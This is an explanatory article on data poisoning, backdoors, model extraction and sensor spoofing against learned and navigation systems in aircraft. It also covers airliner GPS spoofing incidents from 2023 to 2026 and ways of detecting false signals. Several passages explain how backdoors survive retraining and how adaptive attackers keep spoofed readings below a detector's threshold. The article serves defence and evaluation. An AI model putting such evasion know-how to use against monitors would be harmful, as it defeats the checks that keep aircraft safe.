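# Data poisoning, model extraction and sensor spoofing against AI in aircraft: how the threats are tested and detected

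## Where aircraft use learned systems and how these can be attacked

A learned system is software, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to data instead of writing out its rules as they would for conventional software. Small drones use learned systems to follow people and vehicles and to navigate by camera. In recent years, learned systems have also flown modified fighter jets in tests.

Systems trained on data can be attacked in ways that older avionics cannot. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data to change what the system learns. In model extraction, an attacker who can query the trained model, or who has the computer it runs on, may be able to copy it. Sensor spoofing, which feeds a sensor a false but plausible signal, is older than machine learning and also works on conventional navigation, as airline crews have found with false satellite signals since 2023.

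Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Use of the taxonomy is voluntary. The March 2025 edition was still the latest one NIST listed in mid-November 2026.

### Which aircraft fly learned systems today

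The most common learned system in aircraft is probably the tracker in a camera drone. The user picks a person on a screen, a neural network finds that person in each new frame, and the flight controller steers to keep them in view. Some drones also use cameras to estimate their position when satellite signals are weak. Much of the geometry in camera navigation is conventional, and the learned part tends to be recognising landmarks or judging depth. Makers seldom publish their flight software, so it is hard to tell how many drones on sale depend on a neural network for either task.

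The use of AI in fighter jets is better documented. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced on 16 July that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet is part of the VENOM programme, which fits standard F-16s with a kit that automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the core software. A pilot sits in the cockpit and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. According to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), six F-16s have been modified and the pilot still commands take-off. The U.S. Air Force says the simulation runs behind these flights began in 2024. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, DARPA's programme manager for the next phase said the plan is to move from single aircraft to several flying together.

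An attacker can try to spoof an agent through a real sensor, but not through a radar that exists only in simulation. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the DARPA effort until July, told Aerospace America that agents on the VENOM jets must work with exactly the same sensors as the rest of the fleet, whereas earlier research had used some kind of simulation instead. An agent on the X-62A, an older experimental F-16, has also flown on live sensor data. In April 2026 it used an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts against a crewed T-38 in eight flights, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*, which cites Lockheed Martin. The Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown its own agent on a Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*.

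Uncrewed combat aircraft are a less clear case. The US Air Force is buying two types of jet to fly alongside crewed fighters, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert in November. A production contract came in June and the YFQ-44A had a live-fire test in July, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

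In September Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, described the coming Emerald Flag exercise as a new chance to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. Two of each type have since reached Florida for it, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*, and the Air Force wants at least 500 such aircraft by 2032. It is unclear from this whether a neural network flies them. The published test milestones concern handling, data links and the precise execution of an operator's commands, and hand-written software can manage all of these. DARPA expects its work on the F-16s to feed into the programme, so these aircraft seem likely to use learned pilots in future, but they are weak evidence that learned pilots are already in service.

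Certified airliner avionics are a separate case because they use almost no machine learning. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) describes the flight management system as combining satellite, inertial and air data with a navigation database to guide the crew. The system does this with written procedures and equations. The Kalman filter, a standard tool for merging satellite and inertial data, predicts the aircraft's next position from its last known motion, compares the prediction with the sensor reading, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference, which engineers call the innovation. Engineers tune the filter but do not train it on a large dataset, so an attacker has no training data to poison and little to gain from model extraction. Forged satellite signals can still corrupt the filter's position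 estimate.

### One model from first data to retraining

Take a drone that follows people, and suppose that its maker retrains the tracker every few months on footage that customers send back.

To gather training images, the maker films people from the air and downloads public image sets, and labellers draw a box round each person. An attacker can poison this data and may not need access to the maker's own computers. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Some aircraft models are harder to poison. Saab's agents learned from simulated flight hours, so an attacker would have to reach the simulator or its scenarios, which a company can guard more easily than the open internet.

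In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, until its boxes match those drawn by the labellers. Developers often start with a network that someone else has trained, and they inherit whatever is in it, including any backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The NIST taxonomy describes backdoors built to survive when a developer retrains the last few layers on clean data. Before release, the maker tests the tracker on pictures held back from training. This test will usually expose crude poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, but it is almost useless for finding a backdoor because the test pictures do not contain the trigger.

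The maker then loads the model's weights onto the aircraft. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes a typical drone as having a flight controller (with a processor, storage and firmware), sensors, motors, physical ports and a radio link to a ground station. Anyone who buys the drone owns all of this, including the copy of the model inside, and can attempt model extraction for as long as the hardware lasts. With a fighter, an attacker would first have to capture, steal or salvage the computer.

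In flight, the camera, satellite receiver and motion sensors feed the flight controller, which drives the motors. Sensor spoofing and evasion attacks, which use inputs crafted to make a trained model err, both enter through the sensors. The attacker must be close enough for the camera to capture the deception or for a radio signal to reach the receiver, but does not need to have tampered with the training data or the model.

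The footage then goes back into training. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) includes this loop in its general picture of an AI system, which has a training environment, an operation environment, and continuous or periodic fine-tuning on data from operation. The loop gives attackers a second opportunity to poison the model, and this time they may only have to appear in front of a customer's drone. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it takes some control over training. The cases they list are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, none of which involved an aircraft. In all three, the operator kept updating the model on fresh data, some of which the attackers supplied.

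### Drawing the lines between attacks

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data, either by inserting samples or by modifying existing ones. Availability poisoning makes the model worse on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen inputs, so that a tracker might ignore one particular truck. Backdoor poisoning makes the tracker ignore any truck that carries a trigger. It requires the most from the attacker, who must tamper with the training data and later get the trigger in front of the camera. NIST treats changing the model's weights directly as a separate attack, called model poisoning. Kiribuchi and colleagues find the NIST scheme complex and repetitive, with model poisoning listed under three different numbers, and they combine five of its entries under data poisoning.

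The NIST glossary defines model extraction as a privacy attack that "extracts details of the model architecture and/or parameters", though NIST acknowledges that security practitioners would normally use the term "confidentiality" instead of "privacy". An attacker can send the model many inputs and study its outputs, or take measurements from the hardware while the model runs. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from a processor's electromagnetic emissions.

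Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that exact extraction by querying the model is impossible, and that even a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard to obtain, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. However, an approximate copy is usually enough for attackers, because it lets them rehearse other attacks in private. The taxonomy treats extraction as usually a step towards another goal.

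NIST's index of attacks has no entry for sensor spoofing, so the definition here comes from navigation, where spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that looks genuine, which the sensor then reports. The nearest NIST category is evasion. A workable way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a flawless model would also produce a wrong result. Forging satellite signals counts as spoofing because the receiver correctly calculates a false position from them, and improving the software that uses the position won't help unless another source contradicts it. If someone holds up a printed pattern and a tracker loses him, the attack is evasion, because the camera has recorded the scene accurately and a person looking at the same picture would see a man holding a pattern. Engineers counter spoofing by authenticating signals and comparing sensors with one another. For evasion, they retrain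 the model on such patterns or try to prove limits on how far a small change to the input can move its output. Some attacks have features of both, such as false laser echoes placed to exploit a weakness in one particular network.

Jamming is easier to detect than spoofing. It only blocks the true signal, so the receiver loses its position and the crew or the autopilot can register the loss, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position and appears to work normally. Ghazanfari and colleagues list both as threats to satellite navigation and pair them with overlapping defences, including inertial sensors and navigation by camera, radar or lidar.

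Ordinary hacking covers attacks on the computers around the model. NIST leaves those to traditional cybersecurity, but real intrusions can be harder to classify. A thief who logs in with a stolen password and downloads the weights file gets the same model as a successful extractor, but the theft involves no machine learning technique, and ordinary access control would prevent it. If the same intruder edits the training images, the break-in is hacking and the edit is data poisoning, and the maker has to fix both problems. Malware on a pilot's tablet and a corrupted navigation database, two other threats in the survey by Ghazanfari and colleagues, can be purely ordinary hacking.

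The definitions are harder to apply to a staged scene. Suppose somebody leaves a convincing plywood truck in a field. A drone films it, and the model reports a truck, as nearly any viewer would. This is sensor spoofing, because the fault lies in what the sensor was shown. If the model's maker later retrains it on footage from that flight, and a labeller labels the plywood "truck", the same object becomes a poisoned training sample. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the sample and the victim's own staff supply the label.

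The distinction between poisoning and spoofing therefore holds if it is based on how the data is used at a given moment, not on the object in the field. Vassilev and colleagues describe a parallel in industrial plants, where operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal running to keep up with slow drift in the equipment. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during that period can train the detector to accept them, so the real attack later goes unnoticed. The distinction also matters in practice because a defence in flight has seconds to notice a plywood decoy, while the people who curate the training data have months, though they must review many hours of footage.

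### How much the attacker knows

An attack that works for someone with the complete source code may fail for someone without access to the system, so reports should state the attacker's level of access with every result. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including training data and architecture. Black-box access means little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. NIST separates knowledge from capability, which is the attacker's ability to alter training data, inputs, the model or its source code, or to send queries. For example, an engineer at the manufacturer might know the whole system but be unable to change any of it.

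An attacker can evade a model with only black-box access to it. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to design an attack, and then use that attack on the target, because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. If the attacker manages to extract the target model itself, they have close to white-box access. The owner of a shop-bought drone can query it by showing its camera a scene and watching where it goes, and can repeat this many times. Nobody outside an air force can do the same with an F-16.

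The attacker's level of knowledge also affects how to interpret an experiment. Researchers use white-box attacks to find the worst case, so a successful one may overstate what an attacker without inside knowledge of the model could do. Testing a defence only against black-box attacks gives weak evidence that it works.

### How to judge a detector

A detector monitors the data or the model and raises an alarm when it finds signs of attack. A description of its performance needs at least the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of attack-free cases that trigger one. Both rates depend on the threshold the designer sets, and lowering it to catch more attacks also causes more false alarms.

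When attacks are rare, many of a detector's alarms can be false even if its detection rate is high and its false-alarm rate is low. Assume that 100 of 100,000 flights are spoofed, and that a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. It detects 99 of the spoofed flights but also raises false alarms on about 100 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about half of its alarms are real. In general, if *b* is the share of flights under attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *d·b* / (*d·b* + *f·*(1 − *b*)). The table keeps the detection rate at 99% and varies the other assumptions.

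| Spoofed flights per 100,000 | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | about 100 | about 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 10 | about 100 | about 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | about 90 | about 99% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | about 10 | about 91% |

The same detector is nearly worthless on a quiet route and very good near a war zone. Raising its detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one true alarm to the first row, while cutting false alarms tenfold would greatly increase the share of alarms that are true. The false-alarm rate therefore deserves at least as much attention as the detection rate.

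The false alarm rate in the example is per flight, but many detectors run a test every second, and researchers may quote the rate per test. An hour of clean flying contains 3,600 such tests, so a rate of 0.1% per test produces 3.6 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, about 97% of clean one-hour flights would have at least one false alarm.

Delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm. A drone moving at 15 metres a second travels 150 metres in a ten-second delay, far enough to hit a building. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the detector collect more evidence before it sounds, but this increases the delay. A detection rate reported without the delay could include attacks detected only after the drone had crashed.

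The last thing to look for is an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and shapes the attack to pass it. If a detector raises an alarm when the innovation exceeds a limit, an adaptive spoofer keeps every step under that limit. Many machine learning defences have failed against such attackers. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting evasion inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later bypassed 13 published defences, most of which had looked sound against the attacks their inventors chose to try. NIST advises testing any new defence against strong adaptive attacks. This job naturally falls to a red team, an authorised group that attacks a system as an enemy would. DARPA's SABER programme is an attempt to make red teaming routine for military AI.

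## False satellite signals in airliner cockpits, 2023 to 2026

Of the three attacks, only sensor spoofing has a large public record from aircraft in service, and nearly all of it concerns satellite navigation on conventional airliners. In September 2023, crews flying near Baghdad began to report wrong GPS positions, wrong cockpit clock times and failing navigation computers. Some crews could no longer navigate on their own and had to ask controllers for headings. About 20 reports came in at first, according to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials helped to produce.

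Most false signals that reach airliners come from military units trying to send drones and missiles off course. Any airliner within range receives the same broadcast. OPSGROUP found no example of anyone deliberately targeting a civil aircraft.

### Why the signals are easy to imitate

GPS is the American version of a global navigation satellite system (GNSS). In all such systems, each satellite broadcasts a known code, and the receiver measures how late the code arrives and converts the delay into a distance. For satellite *i*, the measured distance is ρᵢ = |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *c·b*, where *x* is the receiver's position, *s*ᵢ the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error of the receiver's clock. The receiver gets *s*ᵢ from orbital data, called the ephemeris, in the same broadcast. Four satellites provide the four equations needed to solve for the three coordinates of *x* and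 for *b*. Someone who forges the signals therefore controls both the position and the time that the receiver calculates.

Ordinary civil GPS signals carry no proof of their origin. Their format is an open public standard, and most devices "blindly" trust what they receive, according to *GPS Interference*, a set of US Federal Aviation Administration slides. The real signals are also very weak after travelling some 20,000 kilometres, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming often comes first, making the receiver lose the real satellites and find the forged signals when it searches again.

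### How one false position spreads

The receiver sends its results to other equipment over a data bus. OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential systems that depend on GPS, and found that crews currently cannot isolate the receiver from all of them.

The flight management system uses the satellite position to steer and to draw the map. Newer versions pick whichever sensor reports the best accuracy, and a spoofed receiver can report very good accuracy. A false position can also disable the backup, because the system looks up radio beacons in a database and rejects those that are actually nearby as too distant. The cockpit display shows the aircraft miles from its true position, which pilots call a map shift, and the autopilot may turn to follow the wrong map. Several crews nearly landed on the wrong parallel runway. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that in September 2023 a false signal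 almost took a private Embraer jet into Iran without clearance.

The aircraft's clock takes its time and date from GPS. Murphy (2026), a senior technical fellow at Boeing, notes in the presentation *GNSS RFI A Manufacturers’ Perspective* that many aircraft functions use that time without checking it against another source. One of the two main networks for text messages between pilots and controllers rejects messages whose timestamps look too old or are in the future, so a wrong clock can cut the crew off from that network.

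Spoofing affects only the enhanced part of a terrain warning system. The basic part measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter. The enhanced part checks for terrain and obstacles ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and GPS altitude with a stored map. A false altitude can trigger a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising far above any mountain, and the warnings sometimes continue until landing. Some weather radars use position data from the terrain computer to filter out ground echoes. Crews have reported storms missing from these displays after spoofing, although OPSGROUP thinks radio interference near the transmitters may explain some of the cases.

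Spoofing can also affect a receiver after the aircraft has left the area. A spoofer may send false ephemeris data for satellites that are below the horizon, with a timestamp several hours ahead. Once out of range, the aircraft picks up the real satellites overhead and appears to recover. When the other satellites rise hours later, the receiver still holds the forged orbits for them, treats these as newer than the real ones, and starts to produce wrong results. OPSGROUP considers this a plausible explanation for a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, whose recorded track jumped for the whole journey after early exposure to spoofing. Only a full reset reliably clears the receiver's memory. In Boeing's data, 92% of affected flights recovered from all symptoms before landing, but the rate for date and time errors was 77%.

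### Counting the affected flights

Three figures circulate widely, and they count different things.

The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted 36,253 reported interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. The figure is often credited to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, but IATA's regional safety head presented it at an ICAO meeting in Doha. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) divides the total into 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing. For the same months, IATA's flight-data programme recorded 998,073 losses of GPS signal, although it covered fewer flights. Per 1,000 flights, there were 0.77 reported events and 79.85 recorded signal losses. The recorded losses include brief dropouts that no pilot would report, but a hundredfold gap suggests that a lot of real interference also goes unreported.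 Some crews told OPSGROUP that they had stopped reporting interference because they saw it all the time.

The second figure, 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024, appears in the OPSGROUP report but comes from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and SkAI Data Services. They searched ADS-B data, the position reports that aircraft broadcast to controllers and to each other. ADS-B takes its position entirely from GPS, so a spoofed aircraft broadcasts its false location. The method misses some spoofing, and the true number could be much higher. The total works out at about 1,300 flights a day, a little below the 1,500 that OPSGROUP gives for August.

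The third figure, about 900 flights a day, comes from Benoit Figuet, the founder of SkAI, which runs the tracking site GPSWise. Hunt reported it in the April 2026 CNN article *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*. The article describes these flights as affected by GPS interference, a wider category than spoofing. The figure is therefore not equivalent to the 900 spoofed flights a day that OPSGROUP's *400% increase in GPS Spoofing; Workgroup established* (2024) gives as an average for the second quarter of 2024.

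GPSWise's figure of 900 looks low for a worldwide count of all interference when compared with Boeing's monitoring. Software on 886 Boeing 777s and 787s logged GPS trouble on 90,532 of 305,510 flights in about 11 months, or roughly 270 flights a day from a small part of the world's fleet. GPSWise may apply a stricter test, or interference may have eased by 2026. Of the affected flights in Boeing's data, 72% lost the signal, 19% had position errors and 9% had date or time errors, so the typical event resembled jamming more than spoofing.

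| Origin of the count | Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA, airline reports | 36,253 | Reported jamming and spoofing events | January 2023 to September 2024 |
| IATA, flight data | 998,073 | Recorded losses of GPS signal | January 2023 to September 2024 |
| SkAI and Zurich, ADS-B | 41,000 | Estimated spoofed flights | 15 July to 15 August 2024 |
| SkAI's GPSWise | about 900 a day | Flights with GPS interference | April 2026 |
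| Boeing, on-board monitor | 90,532 of 305,510 | Flights with any GPS symptom | June 2024 to May 2025 |

Figures also change when other reports cite them. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), by CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, cites the OPSGROUP report for a figure of more than 3,000 incidents a day in August 2024. That is twice the number of spoofed flights in the OPSGROUP report's key findings, and CANSO's figure includes jamming.

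### What crews do, and the warnings they may stop believing

The FAA first published its guide to GNSS interference for pilots in December 2025 and released a heavily revised version 1.1 in March 2026, according to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026). The guide has no regulatory force. The revision adds detail on recognising interference from signs such as time shifts, disagreement between position sources and false terrain warnings, as AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* describes. The FAA advises pilots to check against sources that do not use satellites and to favour approaches based on ground equipment.

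OPSGROUP advises crews to prepare about 45 minutes before a known spoofing area. They should stop the flight management system from using GPS, set the clock to run on its own and, if their airline's procedures permit, switch off the look-ahead terrain warnings at cruise altitude. The first step protects only the flight management system. The GPS receiver stays on, although many pilots believe otherwise, and the terrain computer still gets the false data. During spoofing, the crew can hold a heading, navigate by inertial sensors and radio beacons, and ask controllers to confirm the aircraft's position. Afterwards, they should wait for perhaps ten minutes of normal readings before trusting GPS again, and avoid satellite-based approaches unless they are certain that everything works.

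OPSGROUP ranks the loss of reliable terrain warning as its greatest safety concern. IATA's flight data contain 15,023 terrain warnings in cruise, where an airliner is far above almost any ground, so nearly all of them must have been false. Crews can reasonably ignore such a warning at 11,000 metres, but they may carry that habit over to an approach at night or in cloud, when the warning may be true. OPSGROUP reports that crews already react more slowly, and the FAA warns in its guide that trust in these systems can be hard to win back once lost.

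Obeying every terrain warning is also unsafe. An aircraft that suddenly climbs may enter the path of another, and its collision-avoidance system holds back its own instructions to manoeuvre while the aircraft responds to a terrain warning. One air traffic control centre logged 36 terrain warnings and eight uncoordinated climbs due to spoofing in seven months of 2024. OPSGROUP recommends that crews immediately follow warnings from the radio altimeter, which GPS spoofing does not affect, and agree before the approach how to handle look-ahead warnings. This is sensible, but tired crews would have to tell the two kinds of warning apart within seconds.

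### What investigators have concluded about two crashes

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight from Baku to Grozny crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakhstan's transport ministry issued a preliminary report in February 2025. As Hunt summarises it, the pilots lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings near Grozny, where fog made a landing with radio beacons difficult. They tried twice to land and turned back for Baku. The aircraft then lost its primary controls and crashed during an attempted emergency landing. In October 2025 President Putin said that Russian air-defence missiles, fired at a Ukrainian drone, were responsible.

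Figuet and Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, argue that the aircraft would probably have landed at Grozny if there had been no interference. This credibly explains why it was in danger for longer, but it is their judgement, not a finding in the preliminary report as Hunt describes it. Neither man calls interference the primary cause.

The second crash involved jamming, with no sign of spoofing in the published accounts. A King Air C90 air ambulance crashed near Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) confirmed in its preliminary report that the US military was jamming GPS in the area during the flight. Ryan's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (2026) reports that the crew lost GPS and asked for headings, that three other aircraft also lost it, and that a controller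 asked the military to stop jamming, after which the King Air was cleared for a visual approach. The Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety notice to US government flight crews, says the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by 22 September, and losing GPS would not by itself explain the crash.

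### Catching a false signal

Airliners' satellite receivers already have a built-in check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). With more than four satellites in view, the receiver has more equations than unknowns, so it can test whether the measured distances to the satellites are consistent. It leaves out one satellite at a time, recalculates the position, and compares the measured distances with those the new position implies. If the differences, called residuals, shrink sharply when one satellite is left out, that satellite is probably faulty. RAIM needs at least five satellites to detect a fault and six to identify the faulty satellite.

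RAIM was designed to detect a single broken satellite, and it does that well. If a spoofer forges every signal consistently, all the distances fit the same false *x* and *b*, so the residuals stay small and the receiver reports good integrity. Searching for several bad satellites at once doesn't solve this, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly. With ten satellites, there are ten ways to leave out one and 120 ways to leave out three.

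A receiver can also examine the radio signal itself. Receivers usually judge a signal by its strength relative to the background noise. A spoofer who jams at the same time raises both, so the ratio looks normal, and only a measurement of absolute power shows that something is wrong. Direction is harder to fake, because real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas forged signals from one ground transmitter all arrive from the same place. An antenna with several elements, known as a controlled reception pattern antenna, can compare arrival times across the elements and block most of the signal from one direction. *GNSS integrity*, an Airbus presentation (Lapeyrade, 2025), lists one model that weakens signals from the blocked direction by up to 20 to 40 decibels, a factor of 100 to 10,000. Pilots can similarly use the cockpit frame to shield a handheld GPS from signals coming from the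 horizon.

Airbus flew such an antenna on a test aircraft at the 2025 Jammertest, an annual open-air trial in Norway, but had not yet analysed the results that October. Boeing lists these antennas as work in progress. Murphy says the joint American and European work on a standard has only just begun, and that a major question is how to guarantee an accurate position while the antenna alters its own reception.

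Airliners already compare GNSS with other navigation sources as standard. Production Airbus aircraft use inertial sensors corrected by GNSS, then inertial sensors with ground beacons if GNSS is lost, and finally inertial sensors alone. A sudden jump of 200 kilometres is immediately detectable because the reported position is so far from the one the navigation filter predicted. A slow drift in the false signal is harder to detect because each accepted reading shifts the next prediction. The statistical tests in a drone's navigation filter have the same weakness. Newer hybrid systems keep a purely inertial position alongside the corrected one. No GPS transmitter can corrupt the inertial position in flight, but its error grows over time, so after several hours a small disagreement between the two positions could be due to either an attack or normal error.

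Murphy acknowledges that little is known about how well these cross-checks work. Engineers designed them to detect failed signals, and Boeing describes their effectiveness against spoofing as unquantified. There are no published detection or false-alarm rates for comparing one airliner with another.

Authentication lets a receiver check the origin of navigation data. Europe's Galileo satellites now add a cryptographic tag to their data and release the key shortly afterwards, so a receiver can verify the tag but a forger cannot compute it in time. Lapeyrade says the service, called OSNMA, has been fully operational since July 2025. It should stop forged ephemeris data of the kind OPSGROUP suspects on the Newark flight, at least for Galileo satellites. Someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay may still mislead the receiver, because OSNMA does not prove that a signal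 came directly from a satellite. Airbus tried OSNMA at Jammertest with a commercial receiver and a display on the crew's tablet. The first certifiable standard for airliner receivers that use two frequencies and several satellite systems is due in early 2027, and replacing receivers across a fleet will take much longer.

A separate device that warns of jamming and spoofing may be the quickest improvement. The European Space Agency (ESA) page *Jamming/Spoofing Event Recognition System (JASPER)* describes the agency's project to bring one to the Airbus A320. The German Aerospace Center supplies a flight-tested receiver, and the manufacturer f.u.n.k.e. AVIONICS is turning it into a product, in contact with Lufthansa, Eurowings and Condor. JASPER would be loose equipment, and the aircraft would keep its own receivers. ESA says no comparable system is yet qualified for commercial aviation.

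The partners presented the first-phase results on 22 October 2026, according to *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. JASPER is meant to warn pilots through their tablets and record events for later maps of interference. It will not remove the false signal or correct the position. This phase mostly defined the product and the route to certification, and the published accounts give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. Frequent false alarms would add to the problem pilots already have with false terrain warnings.

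### Who is watching the airspace

On 21 September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported that the FAA has no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. FAA officials cited budget constraints as a key reason, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). The FAA can investigate incidents only after someone reports them, which is a serious gap because crews leave many events unreported.

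The GAO points out that tools for continuous monitoring exist. Europe's air traffic agency, Eurocontrol, uses ADS-B data to map the share of flights losing satellite signals in each region, and GPSWise publishes a live map. The GAO also reviewed eight systems that depend on radio and found that the FAA had not completed a formal risk assessment for seven of them. Weak authentication in text messages to aircraft could let an attacker send a false clearance cancellation. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of the GAO's recommendations, which include continuous monitoring.

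### If a learned system takes position as an input

The affected equipment in this record is conventional, so the record contains no measurements of how a neural network behaves when GPS signals are false. It does show that the network would receive a plausible position, often labeled as highly accurate. A network trained on ordinary flights would have little basis for identifying that position as false.

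Adding inputs helps only if they are independent. Position, altitude, ground speed, time and even the calculated wind can all come from one spoofed receiver, in which case they will agree with each other and all be wrong. Inertial sensors, a radio altimeter or a camera would give the network data that the spoofing transmitter cannot change. Spoofing can also contaminate training data. If an airline saved the Newark flight's track to train a future model, hours of wrong positions would enter the training set without anyone tampering with it.

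The airliner figures are a poor guide to the risk for drones. They depend on where airlines fly, and the people running the transmitters were generally not trying to get past an airliner's checks. Airline crews also had a watch, a second pilot and a controller on the radio to help them notice errors. A small drone may have none of these, and someone targeting a specific drone can first send signals that match its true position, then gradually shift the position they indicate.

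## GPS spoofing that stays below a drone's alarm threshold

A drone's autopilot discards satellite positions that differ too much from its own prediction, so an attacker who wants to lead the drone off course has to keep each difference small. *SSD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack and tests it against three detectors. SSD stands for "state-based stealthy backdoor", a confusing name because the attack is sensor spoofing and its target, an ordinary Kalman filter, has no training set to poison. The attack borrows only the idea of a trigger from backdoors, changing the false signals when the drone begins to turn or accelerate.

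In the paper's second route, malicious code from the supply chain alters the satellite data inside the drone. This is ordinary hacking, although it is closer to what most people would call a backdoor.

### How the filter tests a satellite reading

The filter keeps an estimate *x̂* of the drone's state, which includes its position, velocity and orientation. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation many times a second, and the filter uses these measurements to predict the next state. Errors build up with each prediction, so the filter tracks their likely size in a covariance matrix *P*. At each step it adds an allowance *Q* to *P* for whatever its model of motion leaves out. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, 160 inertial samples arrive for every satellite reading.

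When a satellite reading *z* arrives, the filter calculates the innovation, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, where *H* selects the parts of the state that the receiver measures. Even when nothing is wrong, noise makes the innovation vary, with covariance *S* = *HPH*ᵀ + *R*, where *R* is the covariance of the receiver's noise. The filter then adds *Kr* to its estimate, where *K* = *PH*ᵀ*S*⁻¹ is the gain. The gain gives the satellite reading more weight when the prediction is uncertain (large *P*) and less when the receiver is noisy (large *R*).

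Before it applies the correction, the filter can calculate a test statistic, *q* = *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*. On a single axis, this is the square of the innovation divided by its variance. (Wang and colleagues print the formula without the inverse, presumably by mistake, since their threshold makes sense only with it.) If the noise follows a bell curve and there is no attack, *q* follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals the number of quantities measured. The designer picks a false-alarm rate and reads the matching threshold from this distribution. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives a threshold of 9.21 for two quantities and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

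Suppose a drone tests its north and east positions together, and each innovation has a standard deviation of 2 metres. With a threshold of 9.21, which gives a 1% false alarm rate, an error on the north axis alone passes if it is below 2 × √9.21, or about 6.1 metres. That threshold still causes too many false alarms, about three a minute at five tests a second if the samples are independent. Reducing them to one an hour would require a threshold of about 19.6, and an error of nearly 9 metres would then pass.

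The larger problem is that the threshold applies to each reading separately. Suppose a simplified filter corrects its estimate by a tenth of each innovation. If a spoofer keeps the false position 3 metres ahead of the prediction, every reading passes the test easily, and the estimate moves 0.3 metres per reading. After a minute at five readings a second, the estimate is 90 metres off. Meanwhile, the drone's controller steers to correct the apparent displacement, so the real aircraft moves in the opposite direction.

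Simulations of real autopilot software show the same weakness. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, scales its statistic so that it rejects a GPS reading when the value exceeds 1. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) reports a simulated attack that shifted PX4's estimated position while the statistic stayed below 1 throughout.

### An attack that changes when the drone turns

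Wang and colleagues state the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses false signals that maximise the total distance between the normal and attacked routes while keeping the detector's statistic at or below its threshold at every step.

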